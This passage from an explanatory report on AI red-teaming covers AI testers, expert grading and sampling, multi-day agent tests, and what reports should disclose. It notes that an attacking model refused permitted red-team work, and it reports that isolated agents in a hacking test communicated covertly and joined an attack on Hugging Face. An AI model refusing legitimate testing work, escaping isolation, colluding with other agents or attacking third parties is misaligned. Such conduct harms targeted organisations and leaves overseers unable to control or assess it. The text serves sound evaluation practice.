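An AI tester can also leave gaps by refusing to work. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off step-by-step reasoning in their main attacking model because it refused to write attacks with reasoning on. If an AI tester refuses mainly on the most dangerous subjects, an organiser who counts only completed attempts could mistake its refusals for evidence that the tested system is safe.

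When only experts can grade the replies, making attacks easier to produce worsens the shortage of graders. At six minutes each, 10,000 replies from a health chatbot would take a clinician 1,000 hours to read. The company could have an AI program sort the replies and ask clinicians to check a random sample of those it marked safe as well as those it marked harmful. Clinicians who checked only the replies marked harmful would find false alarms but not the harmful replies the program had missed. If they read 300 replies marked safe and find nothing wrong, the share of harmful ones is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 90 harmful replies among 9,000 marked safe.

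The work left for people is mostly at the beginning and end of an exercise. They have to decide which harms matter, describe how the system will fit into people's lives, judge specialised answers, check the automated graders and decide whether to release the product. Clinicians and affected groups may spend fewer hours writing attacks and more on these tasks, so an organiser who replaces testers with software should not also cut the budget for graders.

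AI agents that work for days need different tests from chatbots. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a hacking test, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Short chats with a single agent could not have revealed this failure, which developed over several days and required the agents to find a way to communicate.

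### What to disclose

Readers can judge a red-teaming report only if they know who did the testing, which risks they tested and for how long. The report should name the evaluator pool and explain how the organiser recruited from it, since an open call and a list of personal contacts can produce very different teams of "outside experts". It should give the hours spent on each risk area, because a total of 200 hours could include only two on one area. It should also state how much testers earned and whether the organiser paid them by the hour, by the task or for each failure they found.

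The report should also include the instructions given to testers. NIST recommends documenting them, and Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without them, since their wording affects what testers produce. If publishing the full text would help attackers, the organiser can still describe its length, the harms it named and whether it included examples or definitions. Under the question bank, organisers should justify withholding any details. They can easily justify withholding a method of making a weapon, but publishing the number of hours testers spent looking for one seems unlikely to help anybody build it.

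The report should separate risk areas where testers tried and failed from areas that nobody tried. It should also give the graders' qualifications, how many graders read each reply, how often they agreed, and whether they saw every conversation or only those that testers had flagged.

For the health chatbot, one entry might show that two pharmacists, recruited through a professional body and paid $100 an hour, spent 20 hours testing the planned release version on drug interactions. They tried 90 cases and reported no failures, and a third pharmacist graded every reply. The entry for advice during pregnancy might show that nobody tested it because the company could not find a midwife in time.
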